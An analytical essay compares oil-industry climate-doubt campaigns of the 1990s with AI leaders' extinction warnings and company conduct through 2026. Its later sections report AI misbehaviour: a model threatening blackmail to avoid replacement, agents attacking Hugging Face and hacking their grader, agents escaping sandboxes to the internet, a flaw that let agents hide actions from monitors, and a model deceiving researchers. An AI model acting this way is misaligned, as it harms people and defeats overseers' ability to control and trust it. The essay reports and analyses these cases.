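A 1995 communications plan from the Global Climate Coalition (GCC) combined doubt about the science with warnings of job losses, higher energy prices and the surrender of American sovereignty to international bureaucrats. In 1997 the coalition used an advertisement showing the faces of smiling children to ask the president not to risk the country's economic future.

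### The API plan of 1998

In December 1997, governments meeting in Kyoto, Japan, agreed on a treaty to reduce greenhouse gases, which the US Senate still had to approve. The following April, Joe Walker of API circulated a plan to defeat the treaty. *Draft Global Climate Science Communications plan* (Walker, 1998) lists 13 contributors, including Walker. Four came from API, Exxon, Chevron and the Southern Company, an electric utility. Most of the others worked for conservative and free-market groups such as the George C. Marshall Institute, Frontiers of Freedom and Americans for Tax Reform.

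Walker and his colleagues thought opponents of the treaty had made a mistake when they "ceded the science" and fought on cost. In their view, this made it too easy to portray the United States as putting its own way of life ahead of the rest of humanity, so American negotiators had made concessions. They argued that if industry could show that the science did not support the treaty, the country would be in "a stronger moral position" and would not need to concede anything.

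They had some evidence that this would work. In a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", the pollsters told people that some scientists saw too little evidence to blame long-term climate change on human activity, and 58 per cent then said they were more likely to oppose the treaty. This may overstate the effect, because the pollsters presented only one side and "more likely to oppose" can mean a very small change of mind. Still, the result shows why the group chose this message over more arguments about cost.

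The group wanted a majority of Americans, including industry leaders, to recognise "significant uncertainties" in climate science and so raise questions with Congress. It defined victory as the point when average citizens and the media "understood" these uncertainties, news coverage balanced the conventional wisdom with views that challenged it, and supporters of the treaty seemed "out of touch with reality". The group could have met all of these conditions without any change in the scientific evidence. Walker and his colleagues added that they might never be able to declare victory unless the treaty failed and nobody proposed another.

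They divided the work into three programmes:

| Programme | Main audiences | Planned activities | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media relations | Science writers, newspapers, radio and television | Recruit and train five scientists; supply information kits, opinion columns and briefings; hold campus debates in ten states | $600,000, plus paid advertising |
| Global Climate Science Data Center | Congress, the media, industry | Set up a non-profit "alternative to the IPCC" with up to 20 scientific advisers and staff on loan from companies | $5 million over at least two years |
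| Direct outreach | Congress, state officials, industry leaders, teachers and pupils | Give briefings; develop school materials with the National Science Teachers Association | $300,000 |

The group expected to need $2 million by November 1998, when governments would meet again in Buenos Aires. It planned to ask API, other trade associations and their members for the money, and to distribute it through organisations such as the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. School materials would not affect a vote that year, but the group hoped they would "begin to erect a barrier" against similar treaties later.

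The five scientists were to be "new faces" without a long record in the climate debate. Audiences tend to discount what an oil company says about oil, so the industry needed speakers who seemed to have nothing to gain. AI companies that warn of extinction do so through their own chief executives instead.

To measure progress, the group proposed to survey the public and government officials before and during the campaign and to track the percentage of news articles that questioned climate science. It would also count the members of Congress and teachers it reached, the letters constituents sent to Congress, the science writers it briefed and the scientists' radio appearances.

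Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan* records that somebody leaked the plan within weeks. Walker was still looking for a "plan champion" and funders when he sent it out, so the memo doesn't prove that anyone approved the budget or set up the data centre. Similar activity did follow. The Los Angeles Times reports a Union of Concerned Scientists estimate that Exxon gave almost $16 million between 1998 and 2005 to at least 43 organisations that raised questions about climate change. Greenpeace put the sum at more than $30 million.

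It is hard to tell whether any of this carried out the plan, because the industry had worked in much the same way before. In 1991 coal and electricity companies had adopted the strategy "Reposition global warming as theory (not fact)", which Supran quoted to the Senate. The memo is much stronger evidence of what people from Exxon, Chevron and API were trying to achieve than of what they went on to do.

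### What the companies told different readers

Supran and Oreskes took a more systematic approach in 2017, comparing what ExxonMobil and its two predecessors had written for different readers. They used 187 documents: the internal papers and peer-reviewed publications that they later searched for temperature projections, 47 other publications such as speeches and reports, and 36 advertorials, which are paid advertisements in the style of an editorial. Mobil had placed advertorials on the opinion page of the *New York Times* every Thursday for decades. Supran and Oreskes repeated the comparison with many more advertisements in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020).

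For the larger collection, Supran and Oreskes searched newspaper archives for company advertisements with words such as "climate", "greenhouse" or "carbon", and collected 1,448. Eight research assistants removed the irrelevant ones, such as those that used a search word in another sense, which left 267 for Supran and Oreskes to read and code themselves. To check that the assistants were applying the same standard, the researchers had everyone sort the same random sample of 100 advertisements, and they agreed 92 per cent of the time.

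They recorded whether each document acknowledged that global warming was real and human-caused, doubted it, did both or took no position. They put doubt that they judged reasonable in a separate category, and coded separately whether a document treated warming as serious and as solvable. The results on whether warming was real and human-caused were as follows, with percentages of the documents that took a position:

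| Documents | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged | Other positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers, 1977–1995 | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) | 3 (15%) reasonable doubt |
| Peer-reviewed publications, 1982–2014 | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) | 8 (17%) in all |
| Other publications, 1980–2014 | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 6 (17%) doubted; 6 (17%) did both |
| Advertisements, 1989–2004 | 457 | 39 | 8 (21%) | 28 (72%) doubted; 2 (5%) did both |

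If the company had been equally likely to take each position in its peer-reviewed publications and its advertisements, a difference this large would occur by chance about three times in a billion. The 457 advertisements include every search result from those years, relevant or not, so the 6 per cent that doubted warming is a share of all those results, not of the company's climate advertising.

ExxonMobil complained that the study obscured "the separateness of the two corporations". Before the merger, Exxon's scientists wrote most of the research and Mobil paid for the advertorials. This is a serious objection to the simplest version of the charge, that one company said one thing to scientists and another to the public, because a disagreement between two companies doesn't show that either contradicted itself.

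Supran and Oreskes replied that they had attributed every advertorial to the company that ran it, and that ExxonMobil inherited responsibility for both predecessors. That argument is about blame and does not remove the problem. Their other evidence is better. Before the merger, Mobil did its own mainstream climate research while running advertisements that challenged such research. Bernstein's primer is one example of what its staff understood. The merged company, which owned both Exxon's research and Mobil's advertising, also kept expressing doubt. In 2000 ExxonMobil advertised in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* against a federal report on climate change, which it said put the "political cart before a scientific horse".

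The company has attacked the researchers in other ways, including a social media campaign that accused them of "manufactured" science. But according to Supran, it has never disputed how they classified any particular document.

Exxon also expressed doubt to its own workforce. Akselrad and Proctor (2026), in *INDRA*, describe an AI tool for searching the archives of the tobacco, chemical and fossil fuel industries. As a test, they examined how Exxon used the word "climate" in 241 documents, of which its employee magazines were the most useful. They found no magazine from 1931 to 1991 that used the word for the planet's climate system or acknowledged that industry was responsible for warming it.

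When the magazines did cover global warming, they were dismissive. In September 1992 *Exxon Today* printed an article headed "Facts Belie Greenhouse Scare", with a cartoon of a judge convicting a jar of carbon dioxide because it looks guilty. In November 1997, shortly before the Kyoto meeting, its editors described the link between fossil fuels and global warming as "only a belief, shrouded in uncertainty". Similar articles followed in 1998 and 1999.

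Akselrad and Proctor call this a coordinated internal denial campaign. Their word counts do not depend on an AI model's judgement, and a separate program checked the quotations against the archive. But the collection is small, and a keyword search can miss articles that discuss a subject in other terms. The magazines are also relevant to what people inside Exxon believed, because an engineer who got his climate science from *Exxon Today* could have sincerely doubted global warming even though colleagues in the research subsidiary had modelled it.

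In 2007, according to the Los Angeles Times, ExxonMobil publicly conceded for the first time since the early 1980s that the climate was changing, largely because of fossil fuels. Supran and Oreskes found 15 ExxonMobil advertisements from 2005 onwards that acknowledged human-caused warming, but 14 did so only by implication, usually by discussing ways to reduce emissions. Thirteen of the 15 used the word "risk". An ExxonMobil manager said in the mid-2000s that Rex Tillerson, then chief executive, wanted a position on climate that was "more sustainable and less exposed".

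ExxonMobil's 2018 press release about fuel from algae, which its former scientist Joseph Weissman has called false, fits this position. The company could promise a climate solution without disputing global warming, and the promise would mean little to people who did not want to cut emissions. If Weissman is right, the company had moved from misleading people about the problem to misleading them about how soon it would have a solution.

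### How much the campaign achieved

Shortly before a Supreme Court hearing on one of the many lawsuits over these statements, an opinion piece in Common Dreams called this the most consequential corporate deception campaign in history. The evidence that the campaign had such a large effect is weaker than the evidence that it took place.

Supran testified that ExxonMobil gave $39 million between 1992 and 2017 to 73 groups that denied climate science. The sociologist Justin Farrell has mapped a wider network of 164 organisations and 4,556 people. Through these groups, the industry's message could reach the public from many apparently independent voices, as Walker's group had wanted, but the figures don't measure how many people changed their minds. Supran also cited research by Matthew Goldberg and colleagues, who found that the more often members of Congress vote against the environment, the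 more money they receive from fossil fuel companies. This could mean that the companies reward politicians who already agree with them.

More direct evidence comes from 2001, the year President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto treaty. State Department staff prepared notes for an under-secretary's meeting with members of the GCC, which had spent $13 million campaigning against the treaty. The staff wrote that Bush "rejected Kyoto in part based on input from you". Such a written acknowledgment from a government is unusual, but officials have good reason to flatter a friendly lobby, and "in part" could mean a large influence or a very small one. It is also unclear whether the input was about climate science or cost.

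The sums were modest for companies of this size. The GCC's largest budget line, for tracking the IPCC, peaked at about $78,000 in 1996. Exxon's $16 million to outside groups averaged $2 million a year. Supran and Oreskes found 28 newspaper advertisements that expressed doubt over 16 years, fewer than two a year, so John Robson was roughly right that there were few. But when he dismissed the whole campaign as a few newspaper advertisements, he left out the lobbying, the funded groups and the work at the IPCC. Supran cites much larger sums, including $2.2 billion that US trade associations spent on advertising and public relations between 2008 and 2018, but most of that spending came after the oil companies had moved away from open denial.

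The order of events is stronger evidence against blaming the American rejection of Kyoto on doubt about the science. The Senate had already opposed such a treaty in 1997, on the grounds that it "could result in serious harm to the United States economy". Walker's group met the following spring because it thought the public had accepted the science of global warming, although the industry, by its own account, was winning the argument about how much it would cost to stop it.

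The oil industry may still have contributed to the delay, because it had also shaped the argument about cost. Throughout the 1990s API hired economists who had worked at the consultancy Charles River Associates, and they wrote reports against a series of proposals, from carbon dioxide controls in 1991 to the Kyoto treaty in 1998. According to Supran, these reports exaggerated the costs of climate policy and ignored the benefits. In 2017 President Trump cited the same consultants' arguments when he announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement.

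Kyoto would probably have failed in the Senate even without advertisements about uncertain science, because cutting emissions would have been expensive and unpopular. Doubt may have mattered more afterwards, because it allowed politicians who disliked the cost to say that they were waiting for better evidence. A campaign for delay can succeed without persuading a majority if enough people think the question is still open. ExxonMobil's *Global Climate Change Everyone's Debate* (1998), a pamphlet for the public, argued for delay. It called climate change "a legitimate concern", recommended more research and quoted a congressional agency as saying that waiting 10 to 20 years to control emissions would make little difference to the atmosphere.

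Martin Hoffert, Flannery's co-author in the 1980s, told the Los Angeles Times that if Exxon had listened to its scientists and endorsed their research, it would have had "an enormous impact". Nobody can test that, and a public endorsement would not have made oil easier to replace. But it would have been difficult for a senator to call the science unsettled if the country's best-known oil company had said it was settled.

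## What AI leaders say about extinction, and why they keep building

### The first warnings

Exxon took thirty years to concede in public what James Black had told its managers in 1977, but several founders of AI companies spoke about the danger of AI before they had products to sell. Elon Musk, who later started xAI, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014 and asked for regulatory oversight, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely. In February 2015, Sam Altman began a blog post by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June, while helping to set up OpenAI, he said that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the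 meantime.

Obsolete, which collected Altman's remarks, suggests that the founders' statements from a decade ago are close to what they really thought. That seems reasonable, because although Altman was about to start a laboratory and would benefit if people took AI seriously, he had no customers or investors to reassure.

According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, now Meta, invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping he would tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world. Oil executives in the 1990s had a similar worry, but Zuckerberg may simply have thought Musk was wrong. When an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical".

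After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the warnings reached a much larger audience. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. The one-sentence statement that followed on 30 May said that reducing the risk of extinction should be "a global priority", but did not ask for a pause. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI.

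Other senior people at AI companies signed alongside Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. They included Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and two of the company's other co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah. Shane Legg and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and two co-founders of xAI also signed. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed too, although the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* the next month that he was "not at all worried" about AI that matches human abilities. The Future of Life Institute lists signatories from four frontier developers and none from Meta.

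The statement is so short that people with very different views could sign it. It gives no probability or date, and it commits nobody to any action. Still, the heads of three leading laboratories were willing to sign a statement that used the word "extinction".

### A softer tone

Altman's public warnings became milder soon afterwards. Early in 2023 he had described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and he urged senators to license AI developers and require outside audits. That November he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His essay "The Intelligence Age", published in September 2024, named only one downside, labour market disruption. In 2025 he wrote that the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable", and told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

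Amodei also changed his emphasis. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay about how good a world with AI could be, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Obsolete attributes the change in both men to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. It allows that they may also have changed their minds as they watched the technology develop, since chatbots had mostly done what their users asked.

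But Amodei kept warning about AI. In 2025 he called a summit of governments in Paris a "missed opportunity" and said that misuse of AI, or AI acting on its own, could threaten millions of lives. OpenAI's statements as a company were gloomier than its chief executive's. In November 2025 it wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", and that research might help to decide whether the whole field should slow down. In a 38-page essay in January 2026, Amodei warned that superhuman AI could do civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly and sensibly, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

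### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints his posts, in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Still, he was optimistic that companies could coordinate, and he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American laboratories to agree on a slower pace. He thought preventing a global race might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

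Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety methods, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making such a system reliably do what people intend. He said the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same.

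Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Samuel Marks as writing that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years. Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time, important staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed.

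None of the three researchers forecast in these posts that AI will kill everyone by 2030. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it *could* happen by the end of the decade. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent over ten years is alarming for a commercial product, but somebody who holds it may still think survival much more likely than not.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026), the head of the company he had left, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more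 capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unlike most warnings about extinction, this one can be checked in time to be useful, by September 2027.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and on its own, but the other two depend on other companies and governments.

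Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

His rivals answered quickly and briefly. Altman agreed that companies should pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would accept the same kind of evaluators. He wrote of "two ways AI progress could go very badly" in a post that gave Scribner's *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (2026) its headline. He did not want to stop development but thought it should be "slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*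 (2026). Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

Musk's support was weaker than it first appeared. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release what they had developed. Withholding releases would do little about the dangers Amodei had described, because one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was not yet public, and AI systems can help build their successors inside a company that releases nothing.

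### October to December 2026

Anthropic had to describe the same dangers to investors in October, when it filed to sell its shares to the public. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the filing from Musk's SpaceX, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies usually list every risk they can think of in these filings, so the wording matters more than the page count. Hubinger had written that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, but Anthropic told investors that people had raised such concerns "both within our organization and by other researchers", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*.

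The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, without saying who holds the view, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Lawyers write these filings with lawsuits in mind, so guarded language is to be expected. Even so, the company was vaguer about what it believes than its employees had been a few weeks earlier.

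In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but insisted that companies must slow down. He outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Altman also returned to the subject that autumn, describing two disasters in a podcast reported in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*. People could cede control of the future to AI systems and be unable to recover it, or one person, company or country could become far too powerful. He later appeared with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, at the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit, where both rejected the idea of gradually handing control to AI. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman said it would be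 "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four. He had written in 2025 that superintelligence would be manageable, but had now moved at least part of the way back to his 2015 position.

### Executives who play the danger down

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has been the most emphatic critic of the warnings. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he says "there is 0% chance" that the world will end in 2030 and calls predictions that it will "not grounded in science". He thinks existing laws on liability and unauthorised entry are enough. Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, reports that Huang also questions the motives of those who warn, though Nvidia's own sales depend on companies continuing to build.

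Huang is right that nobody has scientific proof of the danger, but claiming that the risk is zero also requires evidence, and he has offered little. In 2023 he told a writer for the *New Yorker* that AI was "no different than how microwaves work", because all it does is process data. He has also said publicly that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop, which seems inconsistent with that comparison.

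Others dismiss the risk for different reasons. Yann LeCun, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of an existential threat "complete B.S." and said people should wait for a hint of a design smarter than a house cat. Zuckerberg took a more careful position later, in April 2024, when he said only that nothing the field was likely to build in the next year came close to posing such a risk. He worries more about an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thinks AI is much more likely to save people than to destroy them. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, privately accepts that AI could replace humanity and regards efforts to prevent this as "sentimental nonsense", by several accounts collected by Obsolete.

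Companies also differ in whether they let their leaders do the talking. The Future of Life Institute compared the two kinds of communication in 2025:

| Company | Corporate communications on extreme risks | Leaders' own statements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular | Regular |
| OpenAI | Occasional | Occasional, and more optimistic over time |
| Google DeepMind | Rare | Regular in interviews with Hassabis and Legg |
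| xAI | None | Musk has warned since 2014 |
| Meta | Rare | Rare, and mostly dismissive |
| Z.ai (China) | Rare | Chief executive signed a call to prohibit superintelligence |
| DeepSeek (China) | None | Founder seldom speaks in public |

Google's leaders describe AI's risks differently, much as Exxon's technical papers differed from its advertisements, although all of Google's statements are public. Hassabis has said that the world must take AI as seriously as climate change and respond without the same delay. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive and Hassabis's boss, said at the 2025 Paris summit that the biggest risk could be "missing out". But when asked on television in 2023 about the downsides of AI, Pichai said that humanity might at some point lose control of it.

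### The reasons for building

The most common reason AI leaders give for building is that somebody else would do it anyway. Amodei writes that if Anthropic declined, people would be deprived of the benefits or AI would be left "in the hands of authoritarian powers". An oil company can say something similar, since a customer who cannot buy from Exxon may buy from Saudi Aramco. The argument is stronger when the rival is close. One company's restraint achieves little if a competitor would reach the same point a month later, but it delays the technology by years if the competitor is years behind. Alberto believes that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will find it hard to catch up. If he is right, fear of China is a weak reason for either company to hurry, and their main reason is competition with each other.

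Anthropic's leaders have a second argument, which has no equivalent in the oil business. An AI model may be more or less dangerous depending on who trains it, whereas a barrel of oil warms the planet by the same amount whoever sells it. Amodei therefore thinks a careful leading company can reduce the total risk. It can publish safety methods for others to copy, and its responsible practices can attract good staff, which gives rivals a reason to adopt those practices too. He calls this a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

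Altman's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, made within days of Amodei's essay, is an example of what Amodei has in mind. But a company has more influence when it leads, and leading pushes everyone else to go faster, which Amodei admits is a "real tension". Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic makes its competitors race on both safety and speed, which is not worthwhile if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He adds that Amodei concedes a company in second place can also set an example, though less effectively.

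Amodei's account of what Anthropic is doing also differs from Coxon's, in which the company's staff feel they must get there first. Amodei writes that by "a race to the top" he does not mean hurrying to finish safe AI before somebody else finishes unsafe AI. Perhaps he and many of his employees hold different theories, but in any case, not every developer that considers itself the careful one can be right.

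AI leaders say the benefits could be very large. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. In Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман предупреди за опасността AI да поеме контрола над бъдещето*, a Bulgarian report on the DealBook conversation, Brockman argues more narrowly that people who defend computer networks need the most capable models because criminals already have good ones.

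These are stronger reasons to have advanced AI eventually than to have it as soon as possible, although during a delay people would die of diseases that an earlier AI might have cured. Amodei evidently thinks a year or two of additional safety work is worth the delay, even so. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent could easily justify a longer wait, because a late cure would still help later patients, while extinction would leave nobody to benefit.

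Altman also supports having several developers because he thinks the world is better off when AI projects with different approaches compete. He fears that one company or country could otherwise become too powerful. But competition increases the other risk he fears, losing control of AI, because the more companies compete, the harder it is for any of them to slow down.

Finally, the companies say that none of them can stop alone. Umoh notes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposes depend on coordination across the industry. Zvi finds the same position in Anthropic's filing, where the company said it would lose to rivals if its AI did not learn to carry out AI research. Money also makes restraint harder. Quartz reports that Amodei, in his January essay, called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

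### Why two worried companies would race

Companies can end up in a race that none of them wants. Suppose, for example, that companies A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. In the table, a higher number means a result the company likes better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

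If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies can be sincere about the danger and still end up racing.

The table gives racing alone a 4 even though extinction would kill the winner too. Suppose winning alone is worth 5 if all goes well and nothing if it ends in catastrophe. With a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4. If the chance is above 40 per cent, it is worth less than 3. A would then prefer to slow down as long as it was sure that B would too, and outside evaluators who could confirm that both were slowing down might be all the two companies needed. At lower levels of risk, each would be tempted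 to cheat even if it trusted the other, so they would need a rule with penalties.

An enforceable rule that made both companies slow down would give each of them 3 instead of 2. A company that really faces the choices in the table should therefore ask governments for such a rule, as Amodei did in November. A company can use the example to excuse racing when there is no rule, but not to excuse opposing a rule that would bind everyone. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed a California safety bill in 2024.

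A company may have legitimate reasons to oppose a particular law, such as that it is badly written or binds only some competitors. When Altman told Congress in 2025 that an approval requirement would be disastrous, he was worried about American leadership, and no American law can make a Chinese laboratory slow down at home. But a company might also object because its preferences differ from those in the table. If A expects to win, it may value a race between the two at 3.5 and prefer that to any rule. An executive who agrees with Huang that there is no danger has no reason to value a slowdown. A company's position on binding rules is therefore a better guide to its preferences than its decision to keep racing, because the table predicts that worried and careless companies will both race.

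### The option of not building

The critics' simplest answer is that a company can choose not to build. Goudarzi argued in 2023 that people have more control over AI than over a tsunami, and that its makers could slow down or stop if they are so worried. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he complains about. Karpf thinks people should take Amodei seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

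An AI company could stop training much stronger models without closing. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, so Anthropic could in principle keep selling those. Customers would gradually leave for better products, and the company would lose most of its influence over how others build AI. Those would be serious losses, but a company that expects to fall behind its rivals if it stops can still choose to stop.

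It is harder to say whether anyone else would be safer if Anthropic withdrew. OpenAI would lose the competitor that gives it the most reason to hurry, but the remaining developers might also be less careful. Amodei's argument for staying depends on the second effect being larger. He may be right, but neither he nor his critics have measured either effect.

Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence, but that doesn't meet the condition, because Amodei believes a solution is possible. Outsiders can't tell when the condition is met, since it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Coxon objects to leaving the decision with them at all. He wrote that a gamble of this kind "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the chat program its staff use.

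## Whether AI companies' conduct matches their warnings

Outsiders cannot test Amodei's promise to stop, but they can examine what the companies have already done and how much it cost them.

### Publishing bad news

When the leading developers release a major new model, they usually publish a "system card", a report on how they tested it and what went wrong. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, described a test in which the model, told that an engineer was about to replace it, often threatened to expose his affair. Exxon's scientists also published unwelcome findings, but in technical journals rather than in material for the company's customers.

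Most frontier developers also publish a safety framework, which names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company would then take. Google DeepMind revised its framework twice in 2025 to cover more extreme risks such as "rogue AI", according to the Future of Life Institute. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached the critical level of hacking ability under its framework, and it required monitoring whenever Astra ran with access to tools.

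Some companies publish model cards late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before publishing its card, and xAI released Grok 4 that July but published no card until August. Publication is also easier than slowing down, and a company that writes its own framework can change it.

Letting outsiders examine internal records is riskier. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company allowed two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its internal records of the attack. No oil company in the 1980s invited critics to read its files on carbon dioxide within weeks of writing them. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported on a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses, including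 one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

OpenAI stopped or delayed work three times in 2026, and Anthropic postponed one large project.

| Measure | What stopped | What continued | Position in early December 2026 |
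|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run went on hold | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Over |
| OpenAI, late September | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | Sales and releases of other models | Over since 1 October; training resumed without internet access |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
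| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next flagship model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research | In force until January or later |

OpenAI's agents had learned to hack during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for the results. The company paused this training while it strengthened the environments where models train. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. It puts the computing power needed for ongoing monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of that used by the activity being monitored. A company with a fixed supply of chips would therefore have to do about a sixth less of that activity to make room for monitoring.

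In the same document, OpenAI acknowledges that before August it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not applied it to every run in which models used tools. It therefore used part of the pause to build safeguards that a company so worried about losing control might have built earlier.

OpenAI halted work again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. To test the repairs, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit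 while hiding from its monitors. That assurance doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that its monitors would detect.

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra cost it more in sales. The model was less reliable than OpenAI wanted at staying within its task, getting authorisation and telling the user what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), relying on a *Wall Street Journal* report, adds that the model tried to deceive the company's researchers. Customers had expected Astra to work without help for much longer than earlier models. But OpenAI had launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, and it released a better-behaved Astra seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company was meanwhile raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so investors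 had evidently not been deterred.

These measures are good evidence that OpenAI takes loss of control seriously, but weaker evidence that its leaders fear human extinction. Any company whose software had broken into other people's computers would have to stop and repair it, if only because of the lawsuits.

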